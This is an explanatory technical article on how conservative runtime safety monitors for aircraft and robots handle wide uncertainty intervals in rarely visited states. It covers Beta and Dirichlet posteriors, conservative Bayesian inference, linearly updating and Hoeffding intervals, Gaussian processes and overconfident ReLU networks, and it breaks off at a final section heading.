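# Wide uncertainty in rarely visited states and conservative runtime safety monitors

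## What a runtime safety monitor does with a learned model

A runtime safety monitor observes a system while it operates and outputs an estimate of risk, an alarm, or both. Engineers use such monitors on aircraft, road vehicles and robots, especially those that contain neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can fully check in advance. Many monitors use a model of the system and its surroundings. When engineers can't derive that model from first principles, they have to learn it from data, which are plentiful for ordinary situations and scarce for unusual ones. Where data are scarce, a Bayesian model puts a wide interval around its estimates. A monitor that acts on the pessimistic end of a wide interval will raise alarms in situations that may be safe. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how the interval arises and what the monitor does with it.

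### The monitoring loop

Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes runtime monitoring as a cycle of extracting information from the running system, evaluating whether the system satisfies a required property, and starting a recovery mechanism if it does not. In the standard example, which Torfah traces to a Boeing challenge problem, an autonomous aircraft descends towards a runway while maintenance vehicles on the ground may cross in front of it. A camera-based perception module estimates each vehicle's position, with some error. The monitor must determine from these estimates whether the aircraft can land or should go around, which means climbing away for another attempt.

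Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, strip the scene down to one vehicle with three possible positions and an aircraft in one of three distance zones. The perception module makes fewer errors as the aircraft gets closer. Suppose it reports the vehicle at the right, again at the right, and then in the middle of the crossing. The last report could be correct, or the vehicle could still be waiting at the side. The monitor therefore cannot look up the risk of "the" current state. It computes a probability for each state the world might be in, given the whole sequence of reports $\tau$, and weights the risk of each state by that probability:

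$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid \tau)\, r_h(s)$$

Here $r_h(s)$ is the probability that the system, starting from state $s$, violates its safety specification within a horizon of $h$ steps. The specification might require a minimum distance between the aircraft and all ground traffic. Suppose the reports leave an 80 percent probability that the vehicle is clear of the runway, where the risk is 1 percent, and a 20 percent probability that it is on the runway, where the risk is 60 percent. The estimated risk is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. If the alarm threshold is 10 percent, the monitor raises an alarm and the aircraft goes around. On other systems, the fallback might be to stop, slow down or hand control to a person. The monitor repeats the calculation when the next report arrives.

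The horizon and the threshold are both design choices. If the horizon is shorter than the time a go-around takes, the alarm comes too late to help. A long horizon includes more future movements that nobody can predict well. The threshold sets how much risk the operator will accept before giving up the landing.

### Where the model comes from

The formula requires the probability of each aircraft and vehicle movement and the error rates of the sensors. Even the small landing model in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) has 1,170 states and 5,557 possible transitions between them, and a more detailed one has 10,760 states and 56,577 transitions. Physics can rule out some transitions, since a truck cannot jump from one side of the runway to the other, but it can't be used to work out how likely a driver is to miss a signal to wait.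 So Skurka and colleagues take the list of possible transitions from domain knowledge and learn the probabilities from simulated runs.

A monitor can also skip the model and use a predictor trained to estimate risk directly from observations. Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with two such predictors and found both predictors less accurate, though they note that one was designed for systems with deterministic dynamics, which put it at a disadvantage. The argument for a model is that it adds structure that the observations alone lack. The drawback is that any missing data leaves a specific part of the model poorly learned.

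Gaps in the data a model learns from are normal, and runway records are an example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a runway incursion as any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area for takeoffs and landings, according to Healey, Debban and colleagues (2026) in *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report*. Ryan (2026) reports in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* that there were 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024, only nine of them in the two most serious categories. The National Business Aviation Association, NBAA (2025), cites a rate of about 29.5 incursions of all kinds per million operations in 2024. Together, these figures imply roughly one serious incursion for every six or seven million takeoffs and landings. A model that learned only from this record would have just nine examples of what it most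 needs to recognise among an enormous number of uneventful landings.

Counts this small are also hard to interpret. The 44 percent jump in Ryan's headline is a rise from nine events to about 13. If the underlying rate had not changed, 13 or more of those 22 events would still fall in the second year by chance about a quarter of the time.

Simulation helps because engineers can run as many landings as their budget allows, but an ordinary simulator reproduces the same imbalance. Skurka and colleagues observe that their estimates for frequently visited states become precise very quickly, while those for rarely visited states stay imprecise for a long time. A rarely visited state has few or no examples in the data, but it need not be dangerous. An odd but harmless taxi route can be as rare in the data as a near-collision, and a monitor cannot tell the two apart from the counts alone.

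### What an interval expresses

Bayesian statistics gives "vague" and "precise" an exact meaning. For example, a coin that may be bent has an unknown probability of heads, $\theta$. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ before any toss; a common choice treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The posterior is the distribution after the tosses, calculated with Bayes' rule. A 95 percent credible interval contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. This interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.77 after five heads in ten tosses, and narrows to about 0.47 to 0.53 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

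That interval concerns the coin's fixed but unknown property, whereas a predictive interval concerns future tosses. After the first ten tosses, a 95 percent predictive interval for the number of heads in the next 100 is roughly 22 to 78. After 1,000 tosses it is roughly 40 to 60. A million further tosses would hardly change it, because the number of heads in 100 tosses varies that much even when the coin is known to be exactly fair.

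The part of the spread that disappeared was epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. The part that remained is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the tosses themselves. For $m$ future tosses the variance of the number of heads splits cleanly into the two:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \underbrace{m\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

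With ten tosses on record and $m = 100$, the two variance terms are about 23 and 192, so nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the coin. With 1,000 tosses on record, the terms are about 25 and 2.5.

A risk is a probability, just like $\theta$, so the same distinction applies: its credible interval can be very narrow while the outcome remains uncertain. If data from thousands of similar approaches put the risk of a violation between 4 and 6 percent, the monitor's designers know the risk precisely but still cannot tell which approaches will end in a violation. In a second, rarely seen situation, the posterior mean is also 5 percent, but the credible interval runs from 0.1 to 18 percent. Averaged over the posterior, the chance of a violation on the next landing is the same in both situations. With a threshold of 10 percent, a monitor that uses the mean raises no alarm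 in either situation, while one that uses the upper end of the interval raises an alarm only in the second. More data could cancel or confirm that alarm, but would reveal little more about the risk in the first situation.

### Misses, false alarms and two reference monitors

A monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe cases in which it raises no alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases in which it raises one. Because the two rates have different denominators, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms for each real event when danger is rare. At one serious incursion per six or seven million operations, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would produce roughly 6,000 to 7,000 false alarms per incursion.

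Airports have had real cases of both. On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York struck a fire truck that the tower had cleared to cross about 20 seconds earlier, and both pilots died. The airport had a surveillance system that merges radar and transponder signals to warn controllers of predicted conflicts, but it gave no warning. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), seven emergency vehicles without transponders had gathered close together. Their radar returns kept merging and separating, and the display showed two targets instead of seven. Without high-confidence tracks, the system predicted no conflict, although it did switch on the red entrance lights at the crossing. The NTSB found that the same type of system had warned controllers in time during a 2023 near-collision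 at New York's JFK airport.

Nothing suggests that the LaGuardia system had learned its model from data, so the accident does not test learned monitors. It does show that uncertainty alone does not make a monitor raise alarms, since a poor picture of the scene led that system to give no alarm. In a monitor built to err on the side of caution, the same poor picture would raise the risk estimate. Such caution can also be dangerous. *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026) describes how an erroneous warning light slowed a takeoff in June 2026 and helped to put two aircraft on a collision course.

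Skurka and colleagues compare monitors with an ideal monitor, $M^*$, defined as the one with the smallest average squared difference between its output and the true risk. For a system with known probabilities, $M^*$ outputs the weighted sum $R(\tau)$ from the landing example, calculated with the correct numbers. "Ideal" means only that this is the best estimate possible from the observations. If the perception module reports a vehicle at the side three times while the vehicle is actually on the runway, even the ideal monitor will output a low risk. And if it raises no alarm whenever the risk is 5 percent, one in twenty of those cases will end in a violation, however much data went into the model.

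A cautious, or conservative, monitor never outputs a lower risk than the ideal monitor: $M(\tau) \geq M^*(\tau)$ for every possible sequence of observations. At any shared threshold, every sequence that triggers the ideal monitor also triggers the cautious one, so the cautious monitor's false negative rate can be no higher than the ideal monitor's, and its false positive rate can be no lower. A monitor that always outputs a risk of 100 percent is cautious by this definition, but it would never let an aircraft land. Skurka and colleagues therefore set the task as finding the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one. The ideal monitor requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a real airport, so researchers can compare against it only on test systems they wrote themselves.

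### Two meanings of "coverage"

Interval coverage, one of two senses of "coverage" used in this field, is how often an interval contains the true value. If an engineer computes 95 percent credible intervals for a thousand transition probabilities and 950 of them contain the true value, interval coverage is 95 percent. The 95 percent in a credible interval's label is a posterior probability, which depends on the prior, so a badly chosen prior can give intervals that miss the true value far more than 5 percent of the time.

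State coverage is the share of states, or of operating time, in which the monitor has enough data to give a useful verdict. A monitor can have perfect interval coverage and no state coverage. If it assigns every risk an interval from 0 to 1, the intervals always contain the true value but don't help in choosing between landing and going around. A model with narrow intervals everywhere may seem to have full state coverage but be wrong in many states.

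State coverage also depends on whether one counts operating time or states. If a system spends 99 percent of its operating time in 100 of its model's 1,000 states, and only those 100 have enough data, coverage is 99 percent by time but 10 percent by state. An operator who wants few needless go-arounds will care mostly about the first figure, while someone who worries about accidents will want to know what is in the other 900 states.

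## Why few visits give wide intervals

Many learned models estimate probabilities by counting which state follows each visit to a given state. Suppose a warehouse robot has driven through a corridor 1,000 times and failed on 100 of those visits, where a failure is any violation of the safety specification within the horizon. It has entered a loading bay only ten times and failed once. The observed failure rate is 10 percent in both places, but an estimate from ten visits can easily be far off. If the bay's true risk were 30 percent, the robot would still fail at most once in ten visits about 15 percent of the time.

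### The posterior for a single risk

The usual prior for an unknown probability $\theta$ is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Setting $a = b = 1$ makes it uniform. The probability of $f$ failures in $n$ visits is proportional to $\theta^{f}(1-\theta)^{n-f}$, and multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, so the update is just addition:

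$$\mathrm{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Beta}(a+f,\; b+n-f)$$

With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(101, 901) for the corridor and Beta(2, 10) for the bay. The 95 percent credible interval is about 0.08 to 0.12 for the corridor and about 0.02 to 0.41 for the bay.

The reason for the difference is easier to see in the notation of Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, which describes a Beta prior by its mean $y_0 = a/(a+b)$ and its strength $n_0 = a+b$. The strength acts as a number of imaginary earlier visits. The posterior mean and variance are then

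$$y_n = \frac{n_0 y_0 + f}{n_0 + n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{y_n(1-y_n)}{n_0+n+1}$$

The numerator of the variance cannot exceed a quarter, so the variance depends mostly on the number of visits. The standard deviation is 0.103 in the bay and 0.0095 in the corridor. Once real visits far outnumber imaginary ones, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many visits.

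If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the upper end of the interval is above 0.3, it does so in the bay but not in the corridor. The posterior means are both well below that threshold, at 0.17 in the bay and 0.10 in the corridor. The alarm goes off in the bay because there is a posterior probability of about 11 percent that the true risk there is above 0.3.

A place with no recorded failures can trigger the same alarm. Starting from a uniform prior, after $n$ clean visits the risk is below $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$ with 95 percent probability. This bound is about 0.53 after three visits, 0.24 after ten and 0.003 after 1,000. It falls below 0.3 on the eighth clean visit.

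A model that uses raw frequencies would estimate zero risk after the first clean visit. Skurka and colleagues compared a monitor that used raw frequencies with one that used intervals on unlikely-15, a test system they built with some regions that are extremely hard to reach. In those regions, the frequency monitor sometimes rated high-risk situations as low-risk, while the interval monitor overestimated risk because its intervals were wide. Since unlikely-15 was designed to expose the frequency monitor's weakness, this result shows that the error can be large, but not how often it would occur elsewhere. On the ordinary test systems, the frequency monitor also underestimated many risks, though mostly by small amounts.

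### Several possible next states

A visit usually has more than two possible outcomes. The robot might leave the bay, get stuck behind a forklift or fail. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to $K$ probabilities that add up to one, with a parameter $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state. As Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, set out, the update again adds the counts $k_j$ to the parameters:

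$$\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_1+k_1,\dots,\alpha_K+k_K)$$

Each probability taken alone has a Beta posterior, so the variance formula still holds, with $n_0$ now the sum of all the $\alpha_j$.

In a Markov model the next step depends only on the current state, so learning splits into an independent problem for each state, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018). The 1,000 visits to the corridor therefore provide no information about the bay.

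The interval also depends on the number of possible next states. With a uniform Dirichlet prior ($\alpha_j = 1$ throughout) and one failure in ten visits, the upper end for the bay is 0.41 with two possible outcomes, 0.38 with three and 0.34 with five, which is close to the average number in Skurka and colleagues' small landing model. With twenty outcomes it is 0.18, and the alarm stops. The upper end falls because the engineers have divided "no failure" into nineteen cases and the prior gives each of them as much weight as failure, even though the robot has learned nothing new about failures.

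### With no visits, the interval is the prior

With $n = 0$, the formulas return the prior unchanged, so the width of the interval for a state the robot has never visited is an assumption. The monitor still reports it in the same form as the corridor's interval. The table compares the uniform prior with two others, each equivalent to 20 imaginary visits. The sceptical prior, Beta(10, 10), has a mean failure probability of 0.5, and the optimistic prior, Beta(1, 19), has a mean of 0.05.

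| Prior | Never visited | Loading bay (1 failure in 10) | Corridor (100 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Sceptical | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.21 to 0.54 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Optimistic | 0.001 to 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

In the corridor the choice hardly matters. In the bay it decides whether the alarm sounds. With the optimistic prior, the monitor would also raise no alarm in a room that the robot had never entered. So a Bayesian model does not automatically give wide intervals where it lacks data: someone has to choose a prior that is wide there. (The optimistic prior is also exactly what the uniform Dirichlet with twenty outcomes implies for the failure probability, so an engineer could adopt it without noticing.)

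Using a single prior can also hide a conflict between the prior and the data. Suppose the engineers choose the optimistic prior and the robot then fails on all ten visits to the bay. The posterior is Beta(11, 19), the same distribution that the sceptical prior gives after one failure in ten visits. The data contradict the prior much more strongly in the first case, but the interval is 0.21 to 0.54 in both. Walter and Coolen argue that the update averages the prior with the data, which hides the conflict and leaves "a false sense of certainty".

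### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only what they can defend, for example "we are 90 percent confident that the risk in the bay is at most 1 percent", instead of choosing a complete prior. Infinitely many priors satisfy this statement. The method reports the worst answer that any of them gives to the question at hand.

Suppose the engineers are 90 percent confident that the risk in the bay is at most 1 percent, and want to know whether it is below 0.3. After a run of clean visits, the worst prior consistent with this puts 90 percent of its probability at a risk of exactly 1 percent and the other 10 percent just above 0.3, where clean visits do least to rule it out. Three clean visits are then enough for 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 0.3. The engineers would need fifteen if they had only 10 percent confidence in the 1 percent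 figure, and eight if they used the uniform prior.

A "conservative" method can need less evidence than a uniform prior. For self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many miles without a fatality would justify 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A uniform prior requires about 275 million miles. The conservative method requires only 69 million if the engineers start out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they start out 10 percent confident. The reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence, so the 69 million figure is cautious only if someone can justify the 90 percent.

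When engineers state less about their prior beliefs, the worst case requires much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered software that must have a 99 percent probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. With a uniform prior, it must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. They then kept only three facts about that prior: the probabilities it gives to a failure rate below one in a million, between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand. The worst prior consistent with these facts requires 46,861 failure-free demands. Adding more such facts brings the requirement closer to the uniform prior's, so the tenfold difference measures how much the original result depended on details of the prior that an assessor may have had no grounds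 for.

Failures cause a further difficulty. Suppose the bay has its actual record of one failure in ten visits, and the engineers again state 90 percent confidence that the risk is at most 1 percent. The worst prior now puts that 90 percent on a risk of zero, which a single failure rules out. The confidence that the risk is below 0.3 then drops to zero, and no number of later clean visits can restore it. Salako and Muhammad defend this kind of result as a correct reading of too little evidence. The engineers can avoid it by justifying a floor on the risk as well as a ceiling. In the study of self-driving cars, the floor came from hardware faults such as burst tyres, which no software can prevent. If the engineers could show that the risk in the bay is at least 0.001, the confidence would be about 42 percent.

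The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. After ten clean visits, the prior that maximises the *expected* risk in the bay puts its doubtful 10 percent near a risk of 0.1. An engineer who reused it to find the probability that the risk is above 0.3 would get zero, because the prior puts no probability there. Zhao and colleagues warn that such reuse always errs towards optimism. A monitor that reports both an expected risk and an upper bound therefore needs a separate calculation for each.

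The approach suits events that have never occurred on a running robot and would be too dangerous to wait for. In their 2018 work on robots in extreme environments, Zhao and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle that turns valves, and set the true probability of a catastrophic failure from one of its unsafe states at 1 in 100,000 per step. They started with 90 percent confidence that such a failure was impossible, observed none in 49 missions, and estimated its probability at 3.2 in 100,000. This was about three times the true value, so it erred on the safe side even though the initial belief was false. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues use a later version of the method to compute both the lowest and highest estimates over all permitted priors, which gives an interval for use in an interval Markov model. They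 suggest taking the initial beliefs from safety certification, where standards already sort critical functions into bands by their probability of failure.

### Linearly updating intervals

An interval Markov model gives each transition probability as a range instead of a single number. Suilen and colleagues learn these ranges with an algorithm called linearly updating intervals, which Skurka and colleagues adapted for their monitor. It starts from a whole set of Beta priors, with a range of means and a range of strengths, and tracks the lowest and highest posterior means. It requires engineers to know which transitions are possible, and then proceeds as follows:

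1. Give every unknown transition probability an initial interval $[\underline{p}, \overline{p}]$. Suilen and colleagues use 0.0001 to 0.9999, which assumes almost nothing.
2. Give it a minimum and a maximum strength, $\underline{n}$ and $\overline{n}$, again as numbers of imaginary visits. They use 5 and 10.
3. Collect a batch of data, and count the $N$ visits to the state and the $k$ times that the transition followed.
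4. If the observed frequencies $k/N$ of all the transitions from that state lie inside their intervals, move both ends towards the data using the maximum strength:

$$\underline{p}' = \frac{\overline{n}\,\underline{p} + k}{\overline{n}+N}, \qquad \overline{p}' = \frac{\overline{n}\,\overline{p} + k}{\overline{n}+N}$$

5. If any frequency lies above its interval, use $\underline{n}$ in place of $\overline{n}$ for the upper ends of all the state's intervals. If any lies below, do the same for the lower ends. The old interval then counts for less, and the new data for more.
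6. Add $N$ to both strengths, and return to step 3 with the next batch.

For the loading bay, step 4 gives a failure interval of 0.05 to 0.55, which is wider than the credible interval. For the corridor, it gives 0.099 to 0.109, which is nearly four times narrower than the credible interval. As long as the data agree with the interval, its width is the initial width multiplied by $\overline{n}/(\overline{n}+N)$. For large $N$, it therefore shrinks roughly as $1/N$, whereas a credible interval shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The algorithm tracks only the posterior means, not the spread around each of them, so the interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability.

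Now suppose the robot fails on eight of its next ten visits to the bay. The failure frequency, 0.8, is above the interval's upper end, 0.55, and the frequency of safe visits, 0.2, is below the lower end of its own interval. The algorithm therefore updates both ends using the smaller strength, now 15, and the new interval is 0.35 to 0.65. If it had processed all twenty visits as one batch with nine failures, it would have found no conflict and returned 0.30 to 0.63. The result depends on how the visits are divided into batches, whereas an ordinary Beta posterior does not.

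The underwater study used a slightly different rule, in which only the end of the interval that the data contradict gets the smaller strength. Under this rule, conflicting data can widen an interval. For example, one transition started with an interval of 0.01 to 0.10 and strengths of 100 and 300. If that transition had followed 25 of the next 50 visits, the interval would have become 0.08 to 0.23. In the study's simulated mission, several intervals widened at first, when a few early observations happened to disagree with the earlier missions, and narrowed as more data came in. A wide interval can therefore indicate that the data conflict with earlier estimates, as well as that data are scarce, which a single prior cannot do.

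The interval responds less to conflict as visits accumulate. In the corridor the two strengths have grown to 1,005 and 1,010, so switching between them changes almost nothing, and a sudden rise in failures would shift the interval only slowly. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths. When they swapped the transition probabilities of a 30-state test system partway through learning, their capped version was the only method tested that found the best policy both before and after the change. A cap slows convergence when nothing has changed.

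The initial strengths are another prior choice. Suilen and colleagues varied them on a grid of 100 squares that a simulated robot crossed repeatedly, and saw little difference in how well the learned policies performed, as one would expect where visits are plentiful. But in the bay, with initial strengths of 50 and 100 instead of 5 and 10, the upper end would have been 0.92 after the first ten visits.

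### Hoeffding intervals

Engineers who want to do without a prior can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. For $n$ visits and a permitted error rate $\gamma$, the interval extends on each side of the frequency by

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

If the visits are independent and the probability does not change, an interval built this way with $\gamma = 0.05$ contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that value is. For the bay, $\delta$ is 0.43. The corridor has 100 times as many visits, so its $\delta$ is a tenth of that.

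The Hoeffding formula doesn't use the observed frequency, so its interval must be wide enough for the worst case, a true probability near one half. This makes the interval wider than necessary for rare events. After 1,000 visits without the event, the Hoeffding interval extends to 0.04, while the 95 percent bound from the Beta posterior is 0.003. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) instead uses the Wilson score interval, which depends on the observed frequency and is considerably tighter. For a choice the system has never tried, the paper sets the interval from just above 0 to 1.

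| Interval | Never visited | Loading bay | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Linearly updating | 0.0001 to 0.9999 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.099 to 0.109 |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Wilson score | 0 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

All four methods would trigger the alarm in the bay and none would in the corridor, but they differ in how long the alarm lasts. If the robot keeps failing on 10 percent of its visits to the bay, the upper end of the credible interval falls below 0.3 after a little over 20 visits. The linearly updating interval takes about 35 visits, and the Hoeffding interval takes 47.

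These figures treat each probability separately. To be 95 percent confident that all the intervals in a model are correct together, Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted error equally among the unknown transitions. With 5,557 unknown transitions, the number in the small landing model, each Hoeffding interval becomes about 1.8 times wider. The upper end for the bay rises to 0.88, and the robot would need 154 visits to bring it below the threshold.

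## Continuous inputs: Gaussian processes and neural networks

Visit counts work only if the system returns to exactly the same state. A warehouse robot that measures its speed precisely or uses a camera may never record the same input twice, so almost every count would be zero or one. Engineers could divide the speeds into bands and count visits to each band, but then the intervals would depend on the width of the bands, and data from a frequently visited band would not improve the estimate for an unvisited band next to it. Models for continuous inputs use each observation to inform the estimates for similar inputs. They rely on an assumption about how similar the inputs must be, which largely determines where the intervals are wide.

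### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the unknown function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with a prior mean (usually zero) and a covariance that comes from a kernel, $k(x,x')$. The kernel is large for pairs of inputs whose outputs should be similar. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

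Here $s$ is the prior standard deviation of the function's value, and $\ell$ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation between two values falls with the distance between their inputs.

Suppose engineers want to learn how far a loaded robot drifts sideways when it brakes, as a function of its speed. They have $n$ measurements $y$ at different speeds, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior for the drift at a new speed $x_*$ is a normal distribution, whose mean and variance Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, derive as

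$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values for every pair of measured speeds, and the vector $k_*$ holds those between the new speed and each measured one. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The inverse matrix sets the weights so that noisy measurements, and measurements that largely repeat each other, count for less. The first term of the variance is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. All of $v$ is epistemic, so a predictive interval for the next measurement would add $\sigma^2$ to $v$ to account for the noise.

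If all $n$ measurements were made at one speed, the variance simplifies to

$$v(x_*) = s^2\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+n_0}\right), \qquad n_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the prior correlation between the drift at that speed and at the new one. At the measured speed itself $\rho = 1$, and the variance is $\sigma^2/(n_0+n)$, so $n_0$ acts as a number of imaginary visits, just as the prior strength did in the loading bay. At every other speed the variance stays above $s^2(1-\rho^2)$, however large $n$ becomes. A million test runs at one speed still leave some uncertainty about the next.

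A single noiseless measurement reaches this floor at once. With the squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation at distance $d$ from the measurement is

$$s\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$$

This is about 47 percent of its prior value at half a length scale, 80 percent at one and 99 percent at two, and it stays close to the prior value beyond that. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe uncertainty under this kernel as roughly a constant minus the density of the data, so it is high except near observations.

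With a fixed kernel, the posterior variance of a Gaussian process does not depend on the measurements $y$, which appear only in the formula for the mean. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 10 cm and the robot drifts 30 cm in its first test. That result is three standard deviations from the prior mean, yet the intervals at other speeds are exactly as wide as if the robot had not drifted. By contrast, the variance of a Beta posterior depends at least partly on the outcomes, and linearly updating intervals can react to a conflict between prior and data.

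### When the length scale is too long

Suppose the robot showed no drift in one noiseless test at 1 metre per second, and would hit the shelving if it drifted more than 15 cm in either direction. The table gives the standard deviation of the drift at higher speeds for two length scales, with the prior standard deviation still at 10 cm.

| Speed | Length scale 0.5 m/s | Length scale 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
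| 1.25 m/s | 4.7 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 8.0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 2 m/s | 9.9 cm | 4.7 cm |

At 2 metres per second, the shorter length scale gives a 13 percent probability of hitting the shelving, and the longer one gives about one in 700. With a threshold of 10 percent, the monitor raises an alarm only in the first case. If the drift actually changes on a scale of half a metre per second, the second model understates the uncertainty, and nothing in its output shows this.

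Engineers usually choose $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the data already collected. This step does depend on the measured values. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the marginal likelihood can have several local optima, so the result may be unreliable and depend on where the search starts. The fit also reflects the conditions where data exist. If drift hardly varies at the low speeds the robot normally uses, the fitted length scale will be long, which also narrows the intervals at speeds the robot has never tried.

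Control engineers have derived error bounds that hold at every input at once, but these do not remove the dependence on the kernel. One version appears in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization* by Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), a paper on keeping partly unknown systems inside a safe region. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the true function $f$ satisfies

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \beta\sqrt{v(x)}, \qquad \beta = B + \sqrt{\ln\det(I+K/\sigma^2)+2\ln(1/\epsilon)}$$

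The constant $B$ limits how large and how wiggly $f$ can be, as measured by the kernel. A single bump with the kernel's shape and a height of one prior standard deviation has $B = 1$. With $B = 1$, one measurement whose noise is a tenth of $s$, and 95 percent confidence, $\beta$ is about 4.3, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary credible interval at one input. The bound is more than twice as wide, but it still requires the kernel and $B$ to be known. Sangeerth and colleagues note that engineers typically fit the length scales, then hold them fixed while computing the bound. If the fitted length scale is too long, $f$ may have a much larger norm than $B$, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

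A long length scale is sometimes the cautious choice. *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) uses only the posterior mean, as a map of obstacles. Each observed obstacle point lowers the mean around it, and the robot may go only where the mean is not negative. A longer length scale spreads the effect of each point and keeps the robot further away, so the paper calculates the length scale from the desired clearance and the largest gap between observed points.

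Exact Gaussian processes also become slow on large datasets, since doubling the number of observations multiplies the computation by about eight. Faster approximations can change where the model is uncertain. For example, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the kernel with a finite set of sine and cosine waves and proves an error bound for the result. The waves repeat, so an input exactly one period away from a well-studied one gets the same narrow interval. The paper avoids this by making the period much longer than the system's operating range, which works as long as the system stays within that range.

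### Ordinary networks far from their data

Engineers generally use neural networks for camera images. A standard image classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The network has a single set of weights, so it provides no interval around this number.

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that confidence almost always approaches 100 percent as an input moves away from the origin. An input moving along any straight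 line from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the gap between the two highest scores keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 means a confidence of 88 percent, and a gap of 10 means more than 99.99 percent. The only exceptions are directions in which scores tie and networks with an unusual degeneracy that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce.

Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on other image collections. This scaling pushes pixel values outside the fixed range of real images, and the theorem doesn't apply within that range. But when they clipped the pixel values back into the range, the ordinary networks were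 still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of the images.

Real photographs produced a milder version of the same problem. A network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95 percent on new photographs of those classes and 80 percent on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them. Additional training on the noise images about which the network was most confident lowered its average confidence on house numbers to 26 percent, with no loss of accuracy. But average confidence stayed at 76 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of other objects.

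### Bayesian networks and the Laplace approximation

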